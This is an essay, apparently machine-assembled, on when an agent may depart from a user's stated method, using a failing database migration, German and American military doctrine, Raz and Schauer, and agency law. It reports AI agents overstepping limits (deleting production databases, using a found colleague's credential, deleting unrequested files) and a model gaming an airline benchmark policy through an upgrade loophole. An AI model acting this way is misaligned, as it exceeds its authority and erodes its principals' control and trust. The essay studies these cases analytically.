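# When agents should override the stated method to serve the user's intent

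## What does it mean to put a user's intent above the stated method?

People who delegate work often specify both the result they want and the way to get it. An agent, whether an employee, an officer or an AI program that acts through software tools, can usually follow both instructions. But sometimes the method stops working or begins to work against the result, and the agent has to choose between them. Armies have argued about that choice since the nineteenth century, mostly under the name of commander's intent. Developers and users of AI agents now face it too.

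Suppose a user asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code, to update a database that customers are currently using. The user tells it to use the team's migration script, a program for changing the database's structure. The script updates most of the tables but fails on one. The agent has access to the database and can work out what the script was supposed to do there. Should it write its own commands to change the last table directly?

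The user, or principal, is the person giving the instruction, and the stated method is the script. The user's intent is the result they want and the reason they want it, including limits they would insist on if asked. Those unspoken limits cause much of the trouble. The user may have named the script because it makes a backup first, or because it records each change so that colleagues can repeat it on other copies of the database. Handwritten commands would then produce a correct table but defeat part of what the user wanted. Or the user may have named the script out of habit and not care whether the agent uses it, and the instruction would read the same.

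### Choosing, departing, widening, changing the goal

Four different acts are easy to confuse here. Suppose first that the user had asked for the update without mentioning a script. An agent that wrote its own commands would be choosing a method, possibly a bad one, rather than deviating from a stated one.

Users of coding agents seem to leave most of the "how" to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. These percentages are rough, because a model classified each decision from the transcripts, but the gap is wide. A named migration script belongs to both categories,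 since it is an approach, which users tend to choose themselves, and also a command to run, which they tend to leave to the agent.

If the instruction does name the script, an agent that writes its own commands for the failing table departs from the stated method. The table and the structure the user asked for stay the same, and only the method changes. Deviation in this strict sense is the main subject here.

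Widening the task is different from changing the method. An agent widens the task if, after finishing the last table, it notices duplicate customer records and deletes them without being asked. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a small case in which an agent is asked to tidy a directory of five files. Two are plainly rubbish. Another looks like an old leftover but holds the only copy of the passwords for a running system. An agent that deletes all three has tidied the directory but has also done something outside the task.

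Changing the goal means aiming at a different result. The agent might treat an error-free run as the goal and delete the table causing errors so that the script can finish. It might also decide that the new structure is a mistake and build a better one. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) distinguishes overeagerness, in which a model goes beyond what a reasonable user would expect while still pursuing the user's goal, from scheming and sabotage, in which it pursues a goal at odds with the user's. That distinction is useful, but a changed goal need not be hostile. An agent that improves on the user's design may mean well and still leave the user with a database they did not ask for.

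A departure from the stated method can also do harm even when the goal stays the same. In one of Lim and Neo's test scenarios, a user asks the agent to send finished code to a shared repository. The system rejects the agent's credential, but a nearby file contains a valid one belonging to a named colleague. Using it would get the user exactly what they asked for, but the agent would be acting under another person's identity. The database case would raise the same problem if the handwritten commands needed an administrator's password that the agent happened to find.

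For Qu and colleagues the underlying problem is one of authorisation, separate from whether the agent is competent. Their definition is short enough to give in full. Let A be the set of actions that the user's prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. For an action *op*, let W(*op*) be whatever it changes on the system and R(*op*) whatever it reads, and let S be a list of sensitive places such as stored keys. The action is overeager when

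*op* ∉ A, and either W(*op*) ≠ ∅ or R(*op*) ∩ S ≠ ∅.

The formula holds when an action lies outside what the user authorised and either alters something or looks somewhere sensitive. Commands that rewrite a table alter something, so in the database case the result depends only on A, the actions the user authorised. Naming the script could be read narrowly, as authorising only that script, or widely, as authorising any safe way of reaching the new structure. The formula doesn't determine which reading is right, and much of the disagreement about how much latitude agents should have is about how to fill in A when the user has said very little. An agent that fills it in too generously commits what can be called unsanctioned substitution, which means replacing the user's method or goal with its own, without authority that the user gave or would clearly have given.

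### Orders that state a purpose

Military writers have the best-developed vocabulary for distinguishing intent from method. A detailed order specifies the steps a subordinate should take, while a mission order specifies the result and leaves the steps to the subordinate. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and intended outcome, written so that subordinates can keep working towards that outcome after the plan has failed. Mission command, *Auftragstaktik* in German, is the practice of commanding through purposes and mission orders so that people on the spot can decide.

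The U.S. Army doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) lists three things that a statement of intent may contain. The *purpose* is the reason for the operation as seen from the level above, which is broader than the reason for the unit's own task. The *key tasks* are what the force as a whole must do to succeed. The commander does not assign them to particular units, and subordinates use them to guide their actions when the plan no longer fits. The *end state* is the conditions that should hold when the operation is over, covering the commander's own force, the enemy, the ground and the civilian population. The statement should be a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember without the order in front of them. William Slim, the British field marshal, recalled that he let his staff write his operation orders throughout the war but always drafted the paragraph on intention himself.

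The database request can be put in the same terms. A detailed order might be to apply the script to these twelve tables in this sequence and stop at the first error. A mission order might be to have every table on the new structure by Monday. A statement of intent would add the reasons. Its purpose might be that the billing department starts using the new structure on Monday. The key tasks could be to secure a backup before any change and to keep the shop open to customers throughout. The end state would be every table converted, no record lost, and a log that a colleague could use to repeat the work. The agent would then have a fair idea whether handwritten commands were acceptable, and on what terms. The user in the example gave a result and a method but no reasons, as most people probably do.

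A real mission order can be just as plain. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant, commanding the Union armies in the American Civil War, wrote to his subordinate William T. Sherman about the coming campaign. Sherman was to move against Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army, break it up, and push as far as he could into the enemy's interior, damaging its resources for war. Grant declined to set a plan, writing that he would "leave you free to execute it in your own way", but he asked Sherman to send his plan of operations as early as possible. Sherman replied within the week with the plan and the reason for his task, which was to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or against Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. The reply told Grant what method Sherman had chosen and let him check that Sherman understood the purpose.

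### Why armies needed it

The case for commanding this way is that plans fail and that the person on the spot often sees more than the person who made the plan. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, held that no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. The U.S. Army adds that no single commander knows enough to make every important decision in a battle, or could keep up with the number of them. Under its 1905 regulations, an order that would take long to arrive, or whose author could not foresee the circumstances, should "lay stress upon the object to be attained, and leave open the means".

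Accounts of the practice's origin differ. The U.S. Army traces it to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena. In *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, the historian David Stahel follows more recent German scholarship and denies that it came directly from those reforms. His account begins in 1858, when Prince William, the new regent, ordered his generals to resist premature interference by superiors. Breech-loading rifles then made the battlefield far deadlier and broke up the old columns, which left more to the judgement of middle and junior officers. The Prussian army committed itself to the principle in its 1888 field manual.

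It did so against serious opposition. A group of officers whom contemporaries called the normal-tacticians wanted binding, uniform procedures. They thought an infantry attack had become too complicated to work if everyone improvised, and that local freedom would waste the massed firepower the attack depended on. Stahel thinks the worry was reasonable, and later events partly bore it out. An order to destroy the enemy is broad enough to cover almost any operation, and by the Second World War, Stahel writes, it was not unusual for senior German officers to use such an order as a pretext for pursuing the operations they preferred.

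Mission command was never a general licence to depart from orders. A German training document of 1944, which Stahel quotes from the historian Marco Sigg, put deviation from the order at 5% and adherence at 95%. Sigg's study of three German divisions in the Second World War found little independent action at the lower tactical levels, partly because better communications let superiors direct their subordinates closely. The U.S. Army still wants tight control where many units must act in step, as in the landing phase of a helicopter assault. Both points matter for the failing table, because a coding agent can often message its user, which a Prussian captain could not do, and other programs depend on a live database.

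A subordinate who picks a route under a mission order has not deviated from it, because the order named no route. The subordinate uses the commander's intent to choose well among the open options. When an order does name the route, the subordinate has a harder judgment to make, and must use the intent to decide whether to set aside something the commander actually said. Doctrine allows this too, on conditions. American manuals call the practice disciplined initiative, which means following the plan until it no longer suits the situation, then acting within the commander's intent.

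### Why the question has reached AI agents

A program that only answers questions does little damage if it ignores the stated method, because the user reads the answer before acting on it. Coding agents can do more damage because they act on their own, running commands, altering files and using the network on their users' machines. Qu and colleagues point out that users rarely list what is off-limits, and they cite two losses that resemble the example. In 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records. In 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor erased the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with a backup, during a migration.

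The agents also do more between instructions. In Anthropic's data, a single prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026. Users also check individual steps less closely. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes experienced users moving from approving each action to approving them automatically, with the longest unattended runs passing forty minutes. These users still supervise, and they interrupt more often when something looks wrong, but there is a fair chance that nobody is watching when the script fails.

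Longer tasks leave more room for a method to break down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert, so the measure reflects difficulty, not how long the agent runs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. It also reports that the models still fall short of people on work that calls for judgement and has no checkable answer.

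That weakness is directly relevant to the database case. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which describes the task suite in use up to May 2026, explains that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria a computer can score. Tasks like these can test whether the last table has the right structure, but not whether the user would mind how the agent got there. An agent can be excellent at producing the right structure and poor at judging what the user would mind.

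The failing table raises three questions. When may the agent give up on the script and write its own commands? Which departures from the script still carry out the user's plan rather than replace it with the agent's? What must the agent tell the user about the table it changed by hand, and how soon?

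## What separates helpful initiative from replacing the user's plan?

In the database example, handwritten commands could help one user and infuriate another, depending mostly on why each user specified the migration script.

### Why people specify a method

Some users name a method only as a suggestion. Using a different one does them no harm, and an agent that stops to ask wastes a little of their time.

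Other users name a method because their colleagues' work has to fit with the result. If the agent converts the last table by hand, the script's record of changes will not show it, and when a colleague runs the repaired script next week, it may try to convert the same table again. The colleague then has to deal with the problem and may have no idea that an agent was involved.

A method may also guard against a risk that the agent cannot see. Perhaps the script changes rows in small batches because a single large command once froze the shop's orders for an hour during a sale. Handwritten commands would then work on most days and fail badly on a few, so an agent could deviate many times before learning what the batches were for. A script may also stop on purpose. If it halts because it finds unpaid invoices in a table, rather than because of a typo in the code, its author may have intended it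 to stop there.

When law or company policy requires a particular method, the agent commits a breach as soon as it uses another. Suppose the company has promised its auditors that a second person reviews every program that alters customer records. If the agent alters them with unreviewed commands, it breaks that promise even if every record is correct.

The user may be testing the script because they plan to run it on forty other databases next month and want to know where it fails. If the agent fixes the last table by hand and reports a successful migration, it hides the error the user was looking for.

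Some people prefer the script because they wrote it, can read it, and will have to maintain whatever it leaves behind. Overriding them once may do little harm, but it is their database, and they have less reason to rely on an agent that drops every preference it considers pointless.

Several of these reasons can apply at once. The agent can look for evidence of them, such as a comment in the script, a table listing earlier migrations or a note about code review. Finding none doesn't rule the reasons out, since people rarely write down what everyone on the team already knows.

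### Instructions that replace the agent's own weighing

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the philosopher Joseph Raz imagines a soldier, Jeremy, whose commanding officer orders him to seize a tradesman's van. A friend gives Jeremy strong reasons to disobey. He concedes that the friend may be right about the merits, but thinks this makes no difference because the decision is not a subordinate's to make. Jeremy would refuse to commit an atrocity, but this is an ordinary order.

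Raz explains Jeremy's attitude with two levels of reasons. A first-order reason counts for or against doing something, such as the van's usefulness or the tradesman's need for it. A second-order reason is a reason to act, or not to act, on another reason. Raz calls a reason not to act on another reason exclusionary. On his account, an order is both a first-order reason to do what is ordered and an exclusionary reason not to act on some of the reasons against doing it. The order doesn't have to outweigh those reasons, because it excludes them from the decision.

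Exclusion is less severe than it sounds, for two reasons. First, it stops the subordinate from acting on a reason, but not from thinking about it. An agent can notice that handwritten commands would be faster, and mention it, while still using the script. Second, exclusion covers only some reasons. An instruction to use the script plausibly excludes the agent's view that its own code is neater, since the user has settled that matter, but it hardly excludes the discovery that the script is erasing customers' addresses.

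Raz's later book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) offers a way to find the edge of that scope by separating great mistakes from clear ones. Suppose exactly one number in a long column has a decimal fraction. If the total is a whole number, anyone can see without adding that it is wrong, though perhaps only slightly. A total that is off by thousands may look fine until someone redoes the whole sum. An agent that notices the script is pointed at the wrong database has seen a clear mistake. If it decides after long analysis that the script's whole approach is inferior, it has redone the reasoning that the user's instruction was meant to spare it.

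Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, started from rules instead of orders. He saw a rule as a generalisation that people have entrenched. "No vehicles in the park" rests on the generalisation that vehicles bring noise and danger. The rule excludes too much when it keeps out a military truck that veterans want to mount as a memorial, and too little when it lets in a loud radio. Someone who decides case by case would admit the truck, while someone who follows the rule treats it as a reason to exclude the truck even though that doesn't serve the rule's purpose. Schauer thought this was what having a rule meant. If the park keeper may set the rule aside whenever following it wouldn't serve its purpose, the keeper is deciding by the purpose alone.

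"Make all changes through the script" is a small rule of this kind. It will sometimes apply to a change that would have been safe to make by hand, and a user who wants the rule followed accepts that.

### The charge of rule-worship

In *The Rules of Jurisprudence*, Schauer (1991) replied to six legal scholars who had commented on his account in a symposium. The best-known complaint against following a rule when doing so no longer serves its purpose is older, and comes from the utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who called it rule-worship. If a script's only purpose is to make a backup, and the agent has just checked that a backup exists, insisting on the script benefits nobody.

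*The Deceptive Nature of Rules* defines a rule as a prescription that is meant to promote an end or protect a right but "does not simply recite its objective". That definition also fits a stated method. The paper argues that rule-makers lie by employing rules, because a rule works only if it is presented as more than it is. A user who writes "always use the script" would probably admit to exceptions if pressed, and writes "always" because agents are bad at spotting them. An agent that has found a real exception therefore seems to have no reason left to comply.

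An agent can't reliably tell when replacing the user's method would be better. Suppose the script fails 100 times. In 20 of those cases, handwritten commands would save an hour each, while in the other 80 they would do hidden damage that takes ten hours to repair. A good agent recognises 18 of the 20 safe cases and mistakes only 8 of the 80 dangerous ones for safe. It therefore deviates 26 times and is right more than two-thirds of the time, but it saves 18 hours and loses 80. To save time overall, it would have to be right in more than ten out of eleven deviations. It can't get there by deviating only when it is most confident, because it is equally confident in all 26 cases.

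That defence depends on error rates, so it weakens as agents get better at telling the cases apart. Adams, in a paper for *Philosophical Studies*, defends exclusionary reasons without relying on error rates. People often want a choice to have a certain character, which it can have only if whoever makes it draws on a restricted set of reasons. Adams points to public policies, social roles and organisations. An official who awards contracts should ignore which bidder is a friend, even when the friend's bid would be good for the city, because otherwise the award isn't impartial. A team that routes every change through reviewed code gets something similar, since anyone can know how the database reached its current state without asking about an agent's reasoning at the time.

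I would not stretch this to cover everything a user types.

These arguments are weaker when the user named the script out of habit rather than to enforce a policy. The agent can also ask the user to lift the rule.

### What the law of agency adds

Courts have long had to decide what one person may do on another's behalf. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, which is not a statute but is often cited by judges, summarises the American rules. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between persons in which the agent acts for the principal and under the principal's control. An AI program is not a person, so the duties it sets out do not bind the program as law, but they describe the same problem with unusual care.

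Under Section 2.02, an agent may do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, as well as "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Both depend on what the agent reasonably understands when it decides how to act. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the standard is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the instruction in context. Open Casebook, a collection of free legal teaching texts, illustrates the range with a request to repair a car's brakes. The owner need not authorise a particular socket or say which way to turn it, but has not authorised a research laboratory for new braking technology. Ordering brake parts falls somewhere in between.

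Incidental authority can extend further than a principal might expect. The American Law Institute notes that a federal appeals court cited a comment on section 2.02 in *Dye v. Tamko Building Products*, a case about roofing shingles. The manufacturer had printed contract terms on the packaging, and roofers ordered, opened and installed the shingles for homeowners. The court held that the terms bound the homeowners, because the roofers' authority to buy and install the shingles included authority to accept the terms of sale.

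Section 8.09, by contrast, requires an agent to act only within its actual authority and to "comply with all lawful instructions received from the principal", and from people the principal designates, about its actions on the principal's behalf. Lawfulness is the only qualification in that wording, so there is no exception for instructions that the agent considers inefficient or mistaken.

When a principal names a method, that instruction limits the agent's incidental authority. A mechanic asked to repair the brakes may buy any suitable parts. If the owner adds "use only the manufacturer's parts", cheaper ones would still serve the objective, but the mechanic no longer has incidental authority to buy them, because a lawful instruction rules them out. The remaining question is whether the owner meant "only", and the mechanic has to answer it by interpreting the instruction, not by judging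 which plan is better.

Under section 3.09, authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal "no longer would assent" to the action. An agent that finds the script erasing addresses has therefore lost its authority to keep running it, but it needs separate authority to do something else instead. Permission to stop is easier to get than permission to substitute another plan, and people tend to overlook this when they argue that a plan's failure entitles them to use their own.

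### Four questions about a deviation

The reasons for naming a method, the philosophy and the law together suggest four questions for an agent that is considering a deviation:

1. Does it keep the user's goal?
2. Does it respect the likely reason for the method?
3. Does it stay within the powers the user has already granted?
4. Would the user endorse it on learning of it?

If the answer to any of these questions is "no", the agent has replaced the user's plan without approval. If the script fails because of a misspelt column name, the agent could correct the spelling in a temporary copy and run that. This keeps the goal, the backup, the batches and the record of changes. If the user gave the agent permission to edit code and run it on this database, the agent is also acting within its powers, and most users would be pleased. Handwritten commands that skip the record keep the goal but may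 fail the second question. Dropping the troublesome table fails the first. Borrowing a colleague's credential, as in Lim and Neo's scenario, fails the third however much the user wants the result.

The fourth question is the least reliable because the agent both asks and answers it, by imagining a user who is likely to share its opinions. An agent that has spent an hour on a failing table has already built a case for its own commands, and can easily imagine the user agreeing. A later "thanks, that's great" is also weak evidence, since the user may only be responding to a lucky outcome or a flattering summary.

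The law has partial remedies for this. Under section 2.01, an agent has authority only if its belief about the principal's wishes is reasonable and accords with what the principal has expressed, so the agent should be able to point to something the user said or did, rather than guess from the user's character. Under section 8.06, an agent seeking consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal must disclose every material fact that it knows, or should know, would affect the principal's judgement. "On learning of it" should mean learning that much, including the skipped record and the missing review, though what an agent must actually report is a separate matter. Even with these repairs, the fourth question works better as a veto than as a permission. An agent should stop if it expects the user to object, but it still needs satisfactory answers to the other three questions if it expects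 approval.

### The airline ticket

A well-known AI case shows how hard the second question can be. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database. The score depends on whether the database ends up in the expected state and whether the agent told the customer what they needed to know. A successor, *τ²-bench*, kept its airline tasks. In these tasks, the airline wrote the agent's instructions, so the airline is the principal, although the benchmark's term for the customer is "user".

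When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, the model it released in November 2025, the agent met customers who had basic economy tickets and needed different flights. Under the airline's policy, basic economy flights "cannot be modified", but all reservations, including basic economy, "can change cabin without changing the flights". The answer key expected the agent to refuse. The agent instead upgraded the tickets to a higher cabin and then changed the flights, which the policy allowed once the tickets were no longer basic economy.

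In the airline case, the agent kept to the wording of its instruction, and the dispute is about whether it defeated the purpose. This is nearly the reverse of the failing table, where the agent is tempted to break the wording to serve the purpose.

Anthropic published both readings of the route in the same month. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the launch announcement, called it "insightful (and legitimate)" but conceded that in other contexts it could count as gaming the rules. The *System Card* (2025), the technical report on the same model, described a path "to an outcome the policy was designed to prevent" and a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions.

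Several facts support the first reading. Airlines sell inflexible tickets cheaply so that people who want flexibility will pay more for it, and a customer who upgrades has paid more. The test's designers also accepted some detours. In the example illustrated in Yao and colleagues' paper, an agent refuses to change a basic economy flight, then offers to cancel and rebook it, which the policy allowed within 24 hours of booking. The answer key for at least one τ²-bench task required the agent to upgrade the ticket and then change the flight. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), which uses a later version of the test, also treats the upgrade as a necessary step towards a cheaper nonstop flight.

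That last example also supports the other side. The second change there returned more money than the upgrade cost, so the customer got the flight they wanted and money back, which is odd if the rule exists to make people pay for flexibility. According to the system card, the agent could also downgrade the ticket after changing the flights. The customer would then hold a basic economy ticket for a different flight, which is what the rule forbids, so the rule wouldn't stop anyone who knew this workaround.

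In the reasoning quoted in the launch announcement, the model checks whether each step is permitted and notes that the customer will pay more, but it never considers why the airline has the rule. The system card suggests that empathy drove the behaviour, and reports that the model wrote "This is heartbreaking" about a customer who had to rebook after a death in the family. Sympathy is a decent motive, but it also makes the convenient reading of the rule more persuasive, and the agent's duty was to the airline.

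Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, attributes the problem to the policy. The phrase "without changing the flights" could mean that a cabin change is allowed only if the flights stay the same, or that changing the cabin does not require changing the flights. Even under the stricter reading, an agent that upgrades first and changes the flights afterwards meets the condition when it upgrades. The policy does not specify whether a ticket keeps its basic economy restrictions after an upgrade. Cao ran three other models four times on each of two tasks that depend on this missing rule. The answer key accepted upgrading and then changing the flights in one task, but required refusal in the other. Kimi-K2-Thinking argued in the first task that the restriction survives an upgrade, but attempted the upgrade route in one run of the second.

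The agent stayed within its powers, but the answers to the other three questions depend on a purpose that nobody wrote down. The airline is fictional, so there is no management to ask about that purpose, and the answer keys contradict each other. The upgrade alone seems defensible if the customer keeps the higher cabin and pays for it. It seems indefensible to add the downgrade, which only serves to restore the cheap ticket once the restriction no longer applies.

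The case is weaker evidence about the model's general obedience than its test scores might suggest. Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the original airline tasks and 87.8% on a version that Anthropic corrected, but the corrections also fixed unrelated errors. Sierra, the company behind the test, later revised the airline tasks with help from outside contributors, including Anthropic. According to Cao, the revision changed the simulated customers but not the policy text. One customer now asks for the upgrade and then the change, and the other refuses any upgrade.

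Clearer instructions would have helped more. Anthropic found that the behaviour disappeared when the policy stated that it aimed to prevent any path to a modification. Cao proposes a sentence that would forbid the agent to suggest an upgrade as a workaround unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A customer who asked for the workaround would be refused under Anthropic's wording but would get a new flight under Cao's. The airline would have to decide which outcome it wanted, and the agent could not have worked that out from the original policy.

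## When does military doctrine let a subordinate depart from an order?

The airline never explained its rule, so the agent had to guess when the rule stopped applying. Officers often have to make the same guess about an order. Since the nineteenth century, several armies have tried to reduce the guessing by stating in their regulations when a subordinate may set an order aside.

*Initiative within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2013) follows those conditions through the German manuals. Sonnenberger, a German officer, wrote it as a thesis at the American army's staff college. He worried that subordinates have to decide whether to deviate before they know the outcome, while past cases suggest that superiors judge a deviation by its outcome, praising it as initiative if it wins a battle and condemning it as disobedience if it loses one.

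### The German manuals from 1869 to 1933

In 1869 the Prussian general staff issued instructions for commanders of divisions and larger formations. Junior staff officers drafted them, and Moltke heavily rewrote some parts, including the chapter on command. Commanders were to order no more than was absolutely necessary, and the higher their position, the shorter and more general their orders should be. Officers would often have no orders, and should then act on their understanding of what their superior wanted. This guidance applies when no order has arrived, but it is harder to know what to do about an order that looks wrong.

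The drill regulations of 1888 extended the same freedom to small units. Brigade, regimental and battalion commanders gave their subordinates missions and left the method to them. A battalion commander could bypass a company commander and direct the platoons only if an obvious misunderstanding or mistake threatened to turn the battle in an unintended direction. These rules mainly restrained superiors. In the foreword, King Wilhelm II of Prussia threatened to retire officers who restricted the freedom that the regulations deliberately allowed. He also wanted superiors to punish breaches of the rules on drill and parade, but to correct misunderstandings of the part on battle through instruction.

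In 1906 the infantry's new regulations made it a duty to depart from an order in two situations, on the reasoning that events easily overtake orders sent from the rear. The duty applied when the subordinate had to conclude that the person giving the order could not see the circumstances well enough, or when events had made the order obsolete. In either case, "it becomes an obligation of the subordinate not to obey", or to carry out the order differently, and to tell the superior. The subordinate remains fully responsible.

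The doctrine also warns that willingness to take responsibility does not mean making arbitrary decisions without regard to the whole, or replacing obedience with a know-all manner. But it treats failing to act as worse than choosing the wrong action. An officer who took all of this seriously could go wrong by disobeying, obeying or hesitating.

The next manual appeared in 1921, after the First World War, and covered all the army's branches together. It repeated the 1906 sentences on responsibility and inaction word for word but left out the warning about arbitrary decisions. It also explained deviation in more detail. The mission names the objective, and the leader must not lose sight of it. If events have overtaken the mission, the leader makes a new decision that takes account of them and still fits the framework of the whole. A leader should not abandon a decision without a grave reason,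 but sticking to one rigidly can also be a mistake. Sonnenberger suspects that the warning disappeared because officers acting independently had caused less trouble in the world war than in 1870, perhaps thanks to better communications or a more professional officer corps, though he more or less admits that he is guessing from the omission.

*Truppenführung* ("troop leadership"), the 1933 manual, restored the warning about arbitrary decisions almost word for word, then added, "Autonomy may not become arbitrariness." It extended the duty to act from leaders to every soldier, and required anyone who changed a mission to report it. It also added that a mission containing several tasks easily distracts from the essential one, and that leaders should leave their subordinates free as long as this does not endanger the leader's intent. Sonnenberger takes this last addition as a sign that orders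 had become too long and detailed during the training of the 1920s.

The condition for deviating, that the facts no longer support the order, therefore changed little after 1906, but doctrine dropped the warning against abusing it and later restored it. The warning was needed because an officer may decide that the facts have changed because he dislikes the order. Stahel's account of senior commanders who used broad orders as a pretext suggests that this risk was real, though the warning evidently did not stop them.

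### Leeway, deviation and going beyond the intent

Sonnenberger draws on the manuals and current German practice to distinguish three forms of initiative by how far the subordinate departs from the superior's instructions.

The mildest form of departure is leeway within the mission. A company commander ordered to hold a bridge, for example, decides where to dig in and where to put the machine guns. This leeway requires no special conditions, although some missions leave more room than others. German orders tend to give each unit a single purpose and as few tasks as possible, whereas American orders attach detailed directions to each task and so leave the unit less to decide.

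Deviating from the mission while staying within the superior's intent is a bigger step. German doctrine requires a fundamental change in the situation, meaning that the preconditions for the mission no longer hold. The situation must also call for rapid action, and the subordinate must be unable to get the superior's decision in time, either because the link is down or because events are moving too fast. Even then, the subordinate must still serve the intent. Suppose the company is holding the bridge so that its division can cross the river that night, but enemy aircraft destroy the bridge and the radio is dead. The company commander may leave the ruins and secure a ford two miles upstream, because the division still has to cross. He may not use the loss of the bridge as a reason to attack a village he already wanted to take.

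Action beyond the superior's intent has the weakest basis in the texts. Sonnenberger considers two kinds of case. The first is an opportunity so large that the superior could not have imagined it when forming the intent. The second is an action that can now only bring losses out of proportion to its value, or that would destroy the unit as a fighting body. No manual provides for the second kind, which he derives by extending the idea of a fundamental change while keeping the requirements of urgency and lost contact. He treats unlawful orders separately, because the law always requires a German soldier to refuse an order to commit a crime and doesn't leave the decision to the soldier's initiative.

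For an agent with a failing migration script, the decision depends largely on whether it can contact the user. The user assumed that the script could convert all twelve tables, and that assumption was wrong. But if the user is at a desk and answering messages, the German conditions for deviation are not met, however good the agent's handwritten commands might be. If the user is on a night flight and the billing department needs the tables at eight, the case for deviating is stronger, and it then depends on whether waiting would defeat the user's purpose or merely be annoying.

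### Would the commander have given this order?

According to Sonnenberger, a subordinate can judge whether the situation has fundamentally changed by asking whether the commander would have assigned the same mission had he known how it would develop. Plischke (2016), a German officer who also went through Norwegian staff training, describes in *Are OBL and Mission Command the same thing?* how German officers learn to ask this, along with what they can contribute so that their superior can carry out his intent. If the superior would not have given the order had he known what the subordinate knows now, the subordinate may go as far as not carrying out the mission at all.

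A subordinate can easily answer that question badly by replacing the commander's knowledge with his own instead of adding to it. The company commander at the ruined bridge knows that it is down, but he may not know that engineers with a floating bridge are on their way to that exact spot and expect to find it defended. A superior who knew both facts would still want him there. The more useful question is whether someone who knew everything that both of them know would give the order, but the subordinate has only part of the information needed to answer it.

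German training tries to narrow that gap. According to Plischke, officers train for at least one level above the post they hold, and every officer must pass a written examination in commanding a battalion before qualifying. They also practise deciding whether to depart from an order. In 18 of a surviving set of 22 map exercises from the 1930s, participants at some point had to check their order, set it aside if necessary, and say what new order they would give themselves. That proportion doesn't show how often officers were supposed to deviate in the field, and the 1944 training document put deviation at only 5%. The instructors probably concentrated on these rare cases because they were difficult.

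After the Second World War, Wolf Graf von Baudissin, one of the founders of the new West German army, thought the two questions were not enough. An officer could answer both correctly and still be helping to commit a crime. He pointed out that planned disobedience had brought tactical advantages but was no protection against war crimes. He wanted soldiers to also ask why their superiors wanted a result.

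An army can adopt the principle without adopting the training. Norwegian and German doctrine both treat the what and why of an order as more important than the how. But Plischke found that the Norwegian doctrine was addressed mainly to superiors, who should delegate and avoid excessive detail, while the German regulation also set out what subordinates owed in return and required superiors to tolerate mistakes within limits. He concluded that the idea had practical consequences in Germany but remained a general philosophy in Norway. He says he bases much of this on his own time as a student in both countries.

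The Military Intelligence Service's *German Tactical Doctrine* (1942), an American wartime summary, gives a stricter rule. A leader may change the mission only when unavoidable circumstances or unpredictable events make it impossible to carry out, and must then choose a substitute mission that helps the general plan. As an opponent's summary, it is weaker evidence of German doctrine than the manuals. Its rule differs from theirs when a mission is still possible but has become pointless. The company can still guard a heap of rubble, so the stricter rule would require it to stay, while the manuals would let it leave for the ford.

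In a variant of the example, the first bridge is intact, but a patrol finds a second one upstream, undefended, which would bring the division out behind the enemy. None of the facts behind the order has changed, and the division can still use the first bridge. Yet the commander might well have sent the company upstream had he known about the second. The question of what the commander would have ordered is therefore broader than the condition it is supposed to summarise, because it covers better ideas as well as failed assumptions. German and American doctrine differ on how freely a subordinate may depart from an order because of a better idea.

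### The American version

Under the U.S. Army's 2019 manual, disciplined initiative begins when the plan no longer suits the situation because the enemy does something unforeseen, a new or more serious threat appears, or the unit comes across a "golden opportunity", meaning an option more likely to succeed than what was planned. The undefended bridge would qualify as such an opportunity. The German condition requires that something the order was based on no longer holds, and an opportunity beyond the superior's intent falls under the exceptional form of initiative that depends most on professional judgement. American doctrine includes opportunities in its ordinary definition of initiative, as long as taking them serves the intent.

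The doctrine also requires subordinates to exercise initiative when orders no longer apply or when an opportunity or threat presents itself. An American field manual from 1941 said that inaction and missed opportunities deserved more severe censure than an error of judgement. The German influence is clear, since the wording is very close to the German sentence of 1906.

The drawback of the looser trigger is that the officer has to redo much of the commander's planning to judge whether the second bridge offers a greater chance of success. A destroyed bridge, by contrast, makes the order a clear mistake in Raz's sense, which anyone standing on the bank can see. Almost any plan looks worse than some alternative to someone who sees only part of the situation, so an energetic subordinate can find a golden opportunity most days.

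Under American doctrine, the subordinate has to weigh whether the benefits of the action outweigh the risk of desynchronising the overall operation, and whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent. Desynchronising means breaking the timing between units that depend on each other. If the company moves upstream, the artillery may have prepared its fire to protect the wrong bridge, the traffic police will send the division's trucks down the wrong road, and a neighbouring battalion will have nobody on its flank. The second bridge has to be good enough to justify that disruption. Where time allows, the subordinate should also try to contact the commander first.

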